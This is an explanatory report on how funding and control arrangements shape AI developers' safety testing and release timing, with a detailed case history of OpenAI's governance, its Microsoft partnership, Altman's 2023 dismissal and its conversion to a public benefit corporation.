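# How funding structure shapes risk tolerance, hiring and release timelines at AI companies

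## How funding and control reach a release decision

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Training costs far more than a young company can earn from its first products, and developers have found the money in different places. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, raised it from venture firms and large technology companies, and Anthropic added public shareholders in November 2026. Google DeepMind draws on the profits of its parent, Alphabet. Meta funds its AI work with advertising revenue, and its founder controls the shareholder vote. xAI grew with the backing of Elon Musk's fortune. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, set out to fund itself with venture capital without selling a product first. The Chinese developer DeepSeek began on the profits of a hedge fund.

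Funding structure means who supplies a company's money, on what terms, and which control rights come with it. Risk tolerance is the chance of harm a company accepts in order to train or release sooner. Outsiders can judge it only by what the company does, such as how long it tests a model, whom it hires and loses, and when it holds a product back. Observers disagree about how much of that behaviour funding explains. Several developers have also created bodies meant to put safety ahead of returns, so investors, founders, trustees and staff with shares may all have some influence over the same release decision.

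### Who supplies the money, and what they can do

A funder can vote its shares, appoint directors, write conditions into a contract, or decline to put in more money. It needs no contractual right to decline, and the possibility that it will puts the most pressure on a company that must raise money again within a year or so.

Venture firms buy shares in successive rounds, negotiating a new price each time, and often take a board seat. Adekoya (2025) reviewed the AI holdings of four American venture firms and lists one partner at Andreessen Horowitz on the boards of four AI start-ups, including the French developer Mistral AI. Such directors' actions on safety are harder to document. Adekoya had no internal records, so inferred these actions from public statements and lobbying.

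Strategic investors are companies that also do business with the developer, usually by selling it cloud computing or chips. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, compelled companies to provide information for a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then, public reports put Microsoft's investment at $13.75 billion, Amazon's at $8 billion and Google's at $2.55 billion. In return, the cloud companies received equity and some rights to share revenue, along with consultation, control and exclusivity rights that varied from deal to deal. The developers also had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". The investor therefore risks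 less than the headline sum, and the developer cannot use much of the money to pay salaries while it delays a release. The staff aggregated or anonymised confidential terms, so the study shows what kinds of rights investors received more clearly than which investor held each right.

A strategic investor without a vote can still influence a developer if it also supplies the developer's computing, because it has a say in how much capacity the developer gets and at what price. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it lists, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic partners. Developers can depend heavily on such suppliers. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter that relayed press reports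 of OpenAI's accounts. OpenAI had not filed those figures publicly.

A parent company has more formal power than any other funder. It owns the AI unit, sets its budget, chooses its managers and can fold it into another division. The unit never has to win over a new investor, but it competes for money with the parent's other businesses. A founder who funds the work personally, or who controls the parent's votes, has much the same powers and doesn't have to persuade a committee of investors.

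Public shareholders can vote and sell their shares. One small holder's sale has no effect, but if many sell and the share price falls, it becomes more expensive for the company to raise money by issuing shares, and its staff's shares lose value. Public shareholders' votes may not give them control. At Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, buyers of ordinary listed shares together have 49.9% of the votes on general matters, and the seven co-founders have the rest.

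Lenders normally have no vote. They rely on a payment schedule, conditions in the loan agreement, and a claim to the company's assets if it defaults. Long leases work in a similar way. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a commentary from a firm that deals in private shares, cites a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that would not appear on Anthropic's balance sheet. Worry about debt can also spread from one borrower to the whole industry. AI shares swung sharply in the weeks before Anthropic's listing, partly because of concern about the borrowing behind new data centres, according to a CBS News report reprinted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

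### How money changes behaviour

Funding affects release decisions most directly through runway, which is how long a company can pay its bills from the cash it holds. A developer with ten years of cash can choose to spend four months on extra tests, but one with six months of cash cannot unless someone has already agreed to fund it afterwards.

Compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity over several years largely regardless of revenue, make a company's runway hard to judge. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026 and had made an operating loss of $693 million in the half-year, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. At that rate the cash would last about eighty years. But Anthropic had also committed to some $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion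 due within twelve months, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported from the amended filing. If revenue stopped, its $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover less than two years of payments at that pace. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $16.96 billion, it would total about $68 billion over a year, slightly less than the payments due, before any other costs. A company in that position is in no immediate danger of running out of money, but its contracts make sense only if sales keep growing, and it expects new models to produce that growth.

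Growth matters earlier too, because investors use it to set a company's valuation in a funding round. If a hypothetical start-up raises $10 billion at a valuation of $100 billion before the new money, it sells about 9% of itself. If a delayed product lowered that valuation to $50 billion, it would have to sell about 17% to raise the same sum, leaving founders, staff and earlier investors with smaller shares. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert argued in *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* (Interconnects, 2024) that the sums involved mean a developer must either look normal to traditional investors or already have the money, as a big technology company does. He thought this explained why safety testing at the leading start-ups was becoming more like Big Tech's.

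Employee equity puts the same pressure on staff. Staff at private developers hold much of their wealth in shares they can sell only at a listing or in a tender offer, an organised sale to investors. A release that slips past the date of such a sale, or lowers the share price, costs them money. The Tech Portal reported that when Anthropic listed, most existing holders had to wait up to 180 days to sell, but employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Equity can also reduce the pressure, since a researcher who has already sold their shares can afford to resign over a decision.

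### The counterweights

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Many large American companies register in Delaware, and the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the usual rules for PBCs.

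In practice, PBC status lets directors consider more than shareholders' returns. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Twitter as an example in an Associated Press article that Boston 25 News carried in November 2026. Elon Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that, according to Gadinis, refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the public interest against the price. By the same logic, a PBC's board can hold back a profitable model without having to argue that the delay will pay for itself.

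Only shareholders can sue the board over how it strikes this balance when it decides whether to release a model. Under section 365 of the Delaware statute, directors owe no duty to the outside beneficiaries of the public purpose, so a person harmed by an AI system cannot bring such a claim. (Ordinary product liability is a separate question.) Under section 367, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so 2% would have been about $22 billion of stock. The listed-company rule lowered the threshold to roughly 24,000 shares.

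The claim is still hard to win. A court will accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The statute also requires the company to report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but the board picks the objectives and measures, and it need not publish the report unless the company's charter or bylaws require it. Someone who bought shares to enforce the mission could sue, and so could a shareholder who thought the company was sacrificing too much profit.

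Other counterweights depend on who appoints the directors. A nonprofit can control the for-profit company, as the OpenAI Foundation does, and this gives state attorneys general a role because they supervise charities. A trust with no economic stake can choose directors, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does for a majority of the board. Supervoting shares, which carry far more votes than their economic stake, keep outside investors from taking over, whether the founder who holds them is cautious or in a hurry. A board safety committee can review a release and, if the board has given it the authority, stop it. The committee is only as independent as the directors who set it up and can replace its members.

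### A simple model of delay

These pressures and counterweights meet in one comparison. Suppose a developer has a finished model and can test it for another month. Write *C* for the cost of a month's delay, *H* for the size of a possible harm, *d* for the amount by which a month of testing lowers the probability of that harm, and *s* for the share of the harm that the decision-maker bears or chooses to count. The developer delays as long as

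*s × d × H > C*

In an example with invented numbers, delaying a release by a month for testing costs a company $500 million and cuts the probability of a $100 billion harm from 2% to 1%. The delay therefore reduces the expected harm by $1 billion. A company that bears 10% of the harm saves an expected $100 million by waiting, which is less than the delay costs, so it releases. A decision-maker who counts all of the harm waits, because the full $1 billion exceeds the cost of the delay. The company would break even on waiting if it bore 50% of the harm.

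A second month of testing might cut the probability only from 1% to 0.75%. That reduction is worth $250 million even when all losses are counted, so the most public-spirited board would also release at that point. In this model, caution affects when a firm stops testing, so releasing does not in itself make a firm reckless.

Limited liability can produce a share as low as 10% even when a company's leaders mean well. The owners of a company worth $10 billion can lose no more than $10 billion, however much damage it does. A parent worth a trillion dollars has far more to lose to courts and customers. Funding and control arrangements change the terms as follows.

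| Arrangement | Term | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Venture rounds | *C* | Rises as the next round approaches and cash runs down |
| Cloud investment, compute commitments, debt | *C* | Rises, because payments continue during the delay |
| A parent's profits | *C* and *s* | *C* falls because the unit can survive without the revenue; *s* rises because the parent has more to lose |
| Founder wealth or control | *C* and *s* | Both depend on one person's patience and values |
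| Public shares | *C* and *s* | New cash lowers *C*, but missed forecasts raise it; disclosure and lawsuits may raise *s* |
| Employee equity | *C* | Rises for staff before a chance to sell |
| PBC duty, nonprofit control, trusts | *s* | Directors may count harm to outsiders |

Compute commitments raise the cost of delay because the company must pay for the computing even if it postpones the release. If the $500 million in the example consists of $800 million of lost revenue less $300 million saved on computing, the commitment removes the saving and raises the cost of delay to $800 million. The company could recover some of this by using the idle machines for research.

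Competition and customer demand for safety also affect the calculation, though they have little to do with funding. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, waiting prevents less harm and loses more customers. If half of the expected harm would happen anyway through the rival's product, the harm prevented by waiting falls from $1 billion to $500 million, and even a decision-maker who counts all of it is indifferent between waiting and releasing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that businesses want models they can control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). If he is right, a month of testing earns back part of its cost. This argument is weaker for harms to people who never bought the product than for faults that customers notice.

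Nobody knows the real values of *d* and *H*, and no developer is likely to decide by filling in four numbers. People inside the company estimate *d* and *H*, and funding can also influence the decision through those estimates, because managers who need a release have a motive to believe the low ones.

### Three rival explanations

One view is that investors' demands gradually weaken internal governance, whatever the founders intended. The scholarly version builds on work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used the term "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies tend to abandon their social commitments. For example, a bidder might offer a high price for a clean company because it plans to run it dirty. Each small shareholder might prefer the company to stay clean, but knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, feels little responsibility, and sells. Directors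 foresee this and adopt the dirty strategy themselves to keep their jobs. Hart and Zingales suggested defences such as charter provisions, shares with unequal votes, and boards modelled on those of charitable foundations.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic aimed defences of this kind at the wrong people. The companies weakened ordinary shareholders but left themselves open to "superstakeholders", the staff and suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits and whom the company cannot replace. The chapter's main example is November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and pressure from Microsoft and the workforce brought him back.

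A stronger version of the argument holds that only companies that maximise profit stay at the frontier. Each generation of models needs more computing power than the last, and only large technology companies and very large investors can pay for it. They will not invest billions in a developer that might withhold its product for reasons of conscience when they could back a rival or build their own. A developer that gives up profit for safety therefore loses its computing power, then its researchers, then its place at the frontier. On this account, the surviving companies behave alike regardless of their charters, and a safety structure lasts only until it first interferes with profit.

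Anthropic's listing counts somewhat against this. The company raised $81.3 billion, at a price above the advertised range, from investors who knew they could not outvote the founders or the trust. So investors will fund a company they cannot control, though these may have done so because they expected it to pursue profit anyway. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The hard version also fits a start-up better than a developer funded by a parent company or a founder.

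The second view is that well-designed governance can shield safety decisions from investors. Anthropic takes this position in its registration statement, which presents the trust as a way to balance profit and public benefit. The prospectus is meant to sell shares, but it also warns buyers that their votes will not decide who runs the company, and Anthropic faces legal risk if it misleads them.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School doubt that the arrangement is stable. Their paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) describes a conflict built into both OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise billions from investors who want profit but let self-appointed guardians decide how much of it to give up. The title refers to the ice-cream maker, whose independent board fought its owner, Unilever, over the brand's social mission. Fried and Reiter suggest that this risk can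 explain why Anthropic adopted a "kill switch" with which a supermajority of investors could remove its guardians. A safeguard that investors can switch off may still work in a minor dispute, but it is least dependable when the most money is at stake.

The third view gives leadership and competition more weight than either funding or governance. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test of a PBC comes when public benefit becomes costly, and she asked whether developers would rethink their guardrails as Chinese open-source models gained ground. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow frontier development on its own, only together with the rest of the industry. Although Lambert stresses capital, he also thinks employees mirror their leaders and products come to mirror the employees. If he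 is right, a company with the same trust or charter would make different decisions under a different chief executive.

The three views overlap, and a single delay or rushed launch could fit any of them, but they make different predictions about change. If investors gradually weaken governance, a company should loosen its rules or shorten its tests as a funding round nears or its commitments grow, even with the same leaders and rivals. Developers whose funders can wait longer for returns should also hold back more often. If governance can protect decisions from financial pressure, directors or trustees without a financial stake should sometimes have stopped something profitable against management's wishes and kept their seats afterwards. A pause that management wanted anyway is little evidence of the trustees' influence. If competition matters most, developers with quite different funding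 should speed up together after a rival's launch. If leadership matters most, behaviour should shift when the person at the top changes, even if the funding stays the same.

There is little evidence for testing whether funding structure affects release decisions, because there are few frontier developers and they publicize delays that make them look good but not tests they cut short. Founders also chose their own structures, so a company with a safety trust may be cautious because of the people who wanted the trust, not because of the trust itself. Changes within one company are therefore more informative than comparisons between companies. OpenAI has the longest record of such changes. It went from a pure nonprofit to a profit-making company under nonprofit control and then to a public benefit corporation (PBC), and Altman has been chief executive since 2019 except for a few days in November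 2023.

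## OpenAI under a nonprofit board, 2015 to mid-2024

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit lab. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors pledged $1 billion, but by OpenAI's count only about $130 million arrived, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article in the Economist. Musk later sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. In its reply, OpenAI (2025) described the $1 billion as Musk's personal pledge and said he had paid far less.

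Much of what outsiders know about these years comes from Musk's lawsuit, which reached a jury in spring 2026. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the court documents and warned that Musk's side had selected the exhibits to support his case. In 2016 Altman negotiated a donation from Microsoft of $50 million in computing over three years. A year later OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2, but Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, said the cost ruled it out. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft as a supply of interchangeable chips. Cloud companies would give tens of millions of dollars for the publicity, but they wanted something they could sell in return for larger sums.

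According to OpenAI, Musk asked to control the organization or merge it into Tesla. He left the board in February 2018 after the other founders refused. They lost a major donor just as they concluded that the work would cost billions of dollars.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and give employees a financial stake. OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps in later rounds (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit would own any returns above the cap.

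TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap only at $1 billion. If the stake earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $500 million. If it earned $300 million, the investor would keep all of it. Below the cap, an investor gained from each extra dollar of profit just as in an ordinary company, and had the same reason to want an early release. The cap would give the nonprofit a share of very large profits, but it did little to slow the company down before then.

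OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft planned in early 2023 for a return of $92 billion on about $13 billion, or about seven times its money. The target was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it, and four increases would take it to about $191 billion. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied in court that the return could as easily have been zero.

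David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, calculated that the targets of all the investors totaled $275 billion, including about $6 billion for the nonprofit itself (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The nonprofit would collect the surplus only after OpenAI had paid out all of that, and the annual increases kept raising that threshold. OpenAI dropped the arrangement when it restructured in 2025, explaining that the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate.

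### What Microsoft bought and what the board kept

Microsoft agreed in July 2019 to invest $1 billion, with an option on a second billion. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling the technology. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote to colleagues that month that the cap exceeded the value of 90% of public companies, so she doubted that it constrained much. She expected most of the money to come from selling cloud computing, which the cap did not cover.

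Microsoft also got a veto over some of OpenAI LP's decisions. OpenAI LP could not change its structure, merge, dissolve or distribute profits without approval from investors who had contributed most of its money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. Microsoft had no vote on model releases and no seat on the board.

The nonprofit's board kept control of the company and could dismiss its chief executive. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The board would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI said, according to VentureBeat, that Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology, but Musk's lawyer argued at trial that the 2023 agreement had also given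 Microsoft access to AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license a given technology and would refuse if doing so went against the mission.

On paper, the board's position was stronger than that of most start-up boards. But it had no money of its own to replace Microsoft's, and it relied on management to tell it what the company was about to do. Members of a team under Dario Amodei, who later left to found Anthropic, thought Microsoft had received more access to the technology than Altman had told them. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, summarises this account from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

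### From GPT-2 to GPT-4o

OpenAI made its most cautious release while it had almost nothing to sell. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for spam and disinformation. It published a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated. The nine-month delay cost OpenAI no revenue because the model was not a product.

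GPT-2 helped OpenAI with fundraising. According to Hao, Bill Gates was unimpressed by OpenAI's game-playing systems and its robot hand, and wanted a research assistant that could read and explain books. GPT-2 came closest to that, so researchers set out to train a larger model on more data, partly for scientific reasons and partly to win his approval for Microsoft's investment. Microsoft was therefore influencing what OpenAI built before it had invested any money.

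In 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In 2022 Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice-president, wrote in her notes that the goal people mentioned most inside the company was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had called this target important for securing further investment from Microsoft. The next instalment could be as much as $10 billion.

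OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, during those negotiations. The New York Times reported in February 2023, citing people inside the company, that executives had ordered the launch about two weeks beforehand because they feared a rival would release a chatbot first. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) likewise credits the rivalry between those two companies with bringing forward the boom in generative AI. The evidence of haste comes from such accounts, but directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley testified that they learned of the launch from social media. Altman said the board had discussed a chat product for months and that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology, but he conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release.

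Microsoft's influence is easier to trace after ChatGPT gained users. In January 2023, Altman asked Nadella when he would like OpenAI to start charging, and Nadella said the sooner the better. Altman was in a hurry because a shortage of computing power had forced OpenAI to turn away 50 million people. Paid subscriptions began on 1 February. The exchange shows a chief executive asking his main investor about timing, though it concerned pricing rather than safety testing.

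OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts helped look for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI reported spending over six months on safety work. According to the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests, forecasters OpenAI consulted predicted that waiting another six months would do more to restrain an industry race. OpenAI released the model without that further delay. Microsoft had access before the public, and its Bing search engine had been running on GPT-4 since February.

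OpenAI thus rushed ChatGPT and held back GPT-4 in the same months, under the same chief executive and with the same investor. Funding pressure alone cannot explain the difference. ChatGPT ran on technology that OpenAI had already released in other forms, so managers could tell themselves that more testing would find little, whereas GPT-4 was a large advance. OpenAI could also show GPT-4 privately to Microsoft during testing, so it could use the model to support the investment talks without releasing it publicly.

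GPT-4's safety process had gaps as well. According to the journalist Keach Hagey's reporting, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to the model, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Murati, by then a former technology chief, said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Musk's lawyers alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4 announced in November 2023, without any safety review.

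The time for safety testing shrank again with GPT-4o, a model that handled speech and images as well as text. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post, citing unnamed people at the company, reported that the safety team had to fit its tests into about a week and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. It published the system card in August, three months after the release.

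Comparing GPT-4o's one week of testing with GPT-4's seven months exaggerates the change. The week covered only one team's tests for severe risks, while the seven months covered all of OpenAI's work on GPT-4 after training. GPT-4o was also a smaller step in capability. Still, OpenAI had far more to lose from a month's delay in 2024 than in 2019, because it had paying subscribers to keep and Google, which had rushed out its own chatbot after ChatGPT, was now a direct rival. Pressure from investors and pressure from competitors would both favour shorter tests, so the order of events cannot show how much each contributed.

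### Five days in November 2023

Three directors left the board in 2023 and nobody replaced them. The remaining six were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora. Any four could remove the other two. Sutskever testified that he had been weighing his concerns about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He and some colleagues compiled about 70 pages of internal messages and personnel documents, which he sent to three directors as disappearing messages. The first item on one list was lying, according to a New Yorker investigation cited in Mint's *Why was Sam Altman fired by OpenAI in 2023?*

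The four directors told Murati on the evening of Thursday 16 November that they would make her interim chief executive. On Friday she called Nadella ten or fifteen minutes before they told Altman he was being removed. The board announced at noon in California that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours. By that night OpenAI's head of research had also resigned, and many employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would follow.

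Nadella texted Altman early on Saturday. By the evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary for him and his colleagues, with papers ready to file on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the staff, including compensating them for the equity they would leave behind, would cost roughly $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI.

On Sunday Murati texted Altman that the board would not take him back and did not care if everyone quit, according to messages reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. Late that night Altman suggested to Murati that staff sign a petition saying they would all leave and join him.

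The petition went round on Monday, and 745 of about 770 employees threatened to resign unless the board stepped down. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Staff had a financial motive, because they were partway through a tender offer in which the venture firm Thrive Capital and others would buy their shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and the buyers had not yet wired the money. Fortune (2023) judged it almost certain to fail without Altman. A hypothetical engineer with a 0.01% stake had shares worth $8.6 million on Thursday that might be unsellable by the following week. Thrive and Microsoft were pressing for Altman's return.

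On Tuesday, Altman ran candidates for a new board past Nadella, who rejected Diane Greene, formerly of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. GeekWire reported that he cited their ties to Microsoft's competitors. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a board of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. The share sale went ahead. In March 2024, a law firm's review concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and he rejoined the board. OpenAI never published a written report of the review.

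### Money or misjudgement

The board had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman and used it, but people without a vote reversed the decision in five days. The day after the settlement, Fortune (2023) wrote, "Looks like the money won", and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* later reached much the same verdict. Toner testified that Microsoft's job offer made the threat of a mass exit far more credible and "changed the calculus" for the directors about how to serve the mission. Their power to dismiss the chief executive was then of little use, because if they had accepted the company's collapse, the same researchers would have continued the same work inside Microsoft, which already had the computing power and a licence to the technology, with no nonprofit above them.

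The pending tender offer gave employees a reason to want Altman back. Microsoft's job offer, with its promise to make up their lost equity, meant they could carry out their threat to leave without losing money. Microsoft never needed its formal veto.

Others blame the directors. They gave Murati, their own interim chief executive, less than a day's notice and lost her support over the weekend. They had 70 pages of evidence and published almost none of it. Nadella said he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement, and he called the board's handling "amateur city". He had an interest in saying so, but the complaint is fair, since investors and staff had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation nobody would explain. Murati was the first to sign the letter, but she later testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her, according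 to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). If the board had secured her support and explained itself on the Friday, the workforce might have split.

The order of events suggests that the board's poor handling started the revolt and that Microsoft's money then made it impossible for the board to wait it out. Employees were promising to resign on Friday night, before Microsoft had offered them anything, so the first threats probably came from the board's silence, loyalty to Altman and the threat to the share sale. On Sunday the directors knew that most of the staff might leave and still appointed Shear. They gave way only after Microsoft had made its offer public and nearly everyone had signed the letter. Sutskever's change of mind weakened the board, but the other three directors could still outvote him.

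Other companies could also have hired OpenAI's employees. Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff publicly offered to match any OpenAI employee's pay, according to Fortune (2023), which argued that the threatened brain drain ended the revolt. Nadella testified that his greatest fear was that OpenAI's people would go to Microsoft's competitors. Because researchers were so scarce, a board backed by patient donors would have faced a similar but slower threat.

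Altman's dismissal is also weaker evidence about release decisions than people often assume, because the directors were not trying to stop a particular product. McCauley testified that the reasons were Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies and complaints from senior managers, Piedmont Exedra reported. Safety was relevant because directors cannot judge whether a model is ready if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them. The new board was less likely to pursue this concern. When a lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggested directors had a safety background, he said he had not thought safety was the problem, according to GeekWire.

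### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. Computing was the resource OpenAI was shortest of, and it pledged the team 20% of what it had secured to date, over the next four years.

Even if OpenAI had fully honored the pledge, the promised amount would have shrunk as a share of its computing capacity as that capacity grew. If capacity grew tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people with knowledge of the team, that the team had never come close to receiving the promised amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI has published no figures that would confirm or refute this.

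Sutskever and Leike resigned on 14 May 2024, the day after the launch of GPT-4o. Three days later Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power for its research and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike was unusually open for a departing employee. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, those who criticised the company risked losing their vested equity.

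Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He and Brockman then published a longer answer. They pointed to the work that had gone into releasing GPT-4 safely, said OpenAI would delay a launch if its safety standards required it, and argued that researchers learn about risk partly by putting models into use. They did not give a figure for the team's computing power. Later that month, the board created a safety and security committee that included Altman.

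OpenAI was short of chips, whoever was to blame for how it divided them. Nadella testified that even Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. Chips used for long-term safety research could not serve paying customers or train the next model, and OpenAI needed both the customers and the model to raise its next round. Nobody outside the safety teams lost money when those teams' work fell behind. Lawyers for Microsoft and OpenAI argued that OpenAI's mission needed huge amounts of computing and therefore a rich partner. At the trial, Rosie Campbell, who worked on another OpenAI safety team until the company dissolved that one as well later in 2024, accepted that commercial products needed that much computing but said the mission did not necessarily.

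## OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation, 2024 to 2026

By the autumn of 2024, investors would no longer give OpenAI billions of dollars on capped-profit terms. They wanted ordinary shares with no limit on returns, which OpenAI's structure did not allow. So they invested first and set a deadline for the company to change its structure.

### Money with a deadline

In October 2024, Thrive Capital led a $6.6 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $157 billion. According to press accounts, OpenAI had two years to become a company with uncapped shares. If it failed, the investors could demand their money back or renegotiate the price. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and would probably have spent the money well before October 2026. To repay it, the company would have had to raise money from new investors just after missing the deadline it had agreed to.

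SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, set a shorter deadline. In March 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, with $10 billion due in April and the rest towards the end of the year. If OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025, SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion. The $20 billion at risk was well over half of OpenAI's costs for 2025. SoftBank could also carry out its threat more easily, because it only had to withhold future payments.

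The funding conditions that became public concerned ownership rather than models or testing. But the simplest way to meet them was to end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, and the nonprofit's board was the only body that could stop a release against management's wishes.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would exchange control for a shareholding and spend the proceeds on charitable work in fields such as health and education. The board said that investors needed conventional equity and "less structural bespokeness" to provide capital on the scale OpenAI sought.

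A charity's assets must stay with its charitable purpose, and the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could go to court to block the conversion. Control of a leading AI developer is a valuable asset, so the nonprofit had to receive a fair price for it. In February 2025 Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board rejected the offer, but the attorneys general now had a figure to compare with whatever OpenAI proposed to pay.

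Musk also asked a federal court to halt the conversion. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 but offered an early trial. Meta, a competitor, had already urged California to intervene. In April, a group that included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and several former OpenAI employees wrote to both attorneys general. They argued that money could not compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because its directors had a legal duty to the mission that the states could enforce, and an ordinary company's directors would have no such duty.

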